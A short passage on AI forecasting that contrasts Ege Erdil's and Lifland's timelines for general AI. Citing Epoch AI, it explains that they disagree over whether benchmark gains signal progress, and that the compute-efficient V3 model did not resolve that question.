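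Forecasters who knew V3 well still disagreed about when general AI would arrive. Ege Erdil, who reconstructed V3's training compute in detail, has argued that it is decades away, while Lifland, who used V3 as a data point, had a median of about 2031. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, they differ mainly over how strongly rising benchmark scores indicate progress towards AI that can do human work. V3 reached existing scores with less compute, so it could not settle that disagreement.
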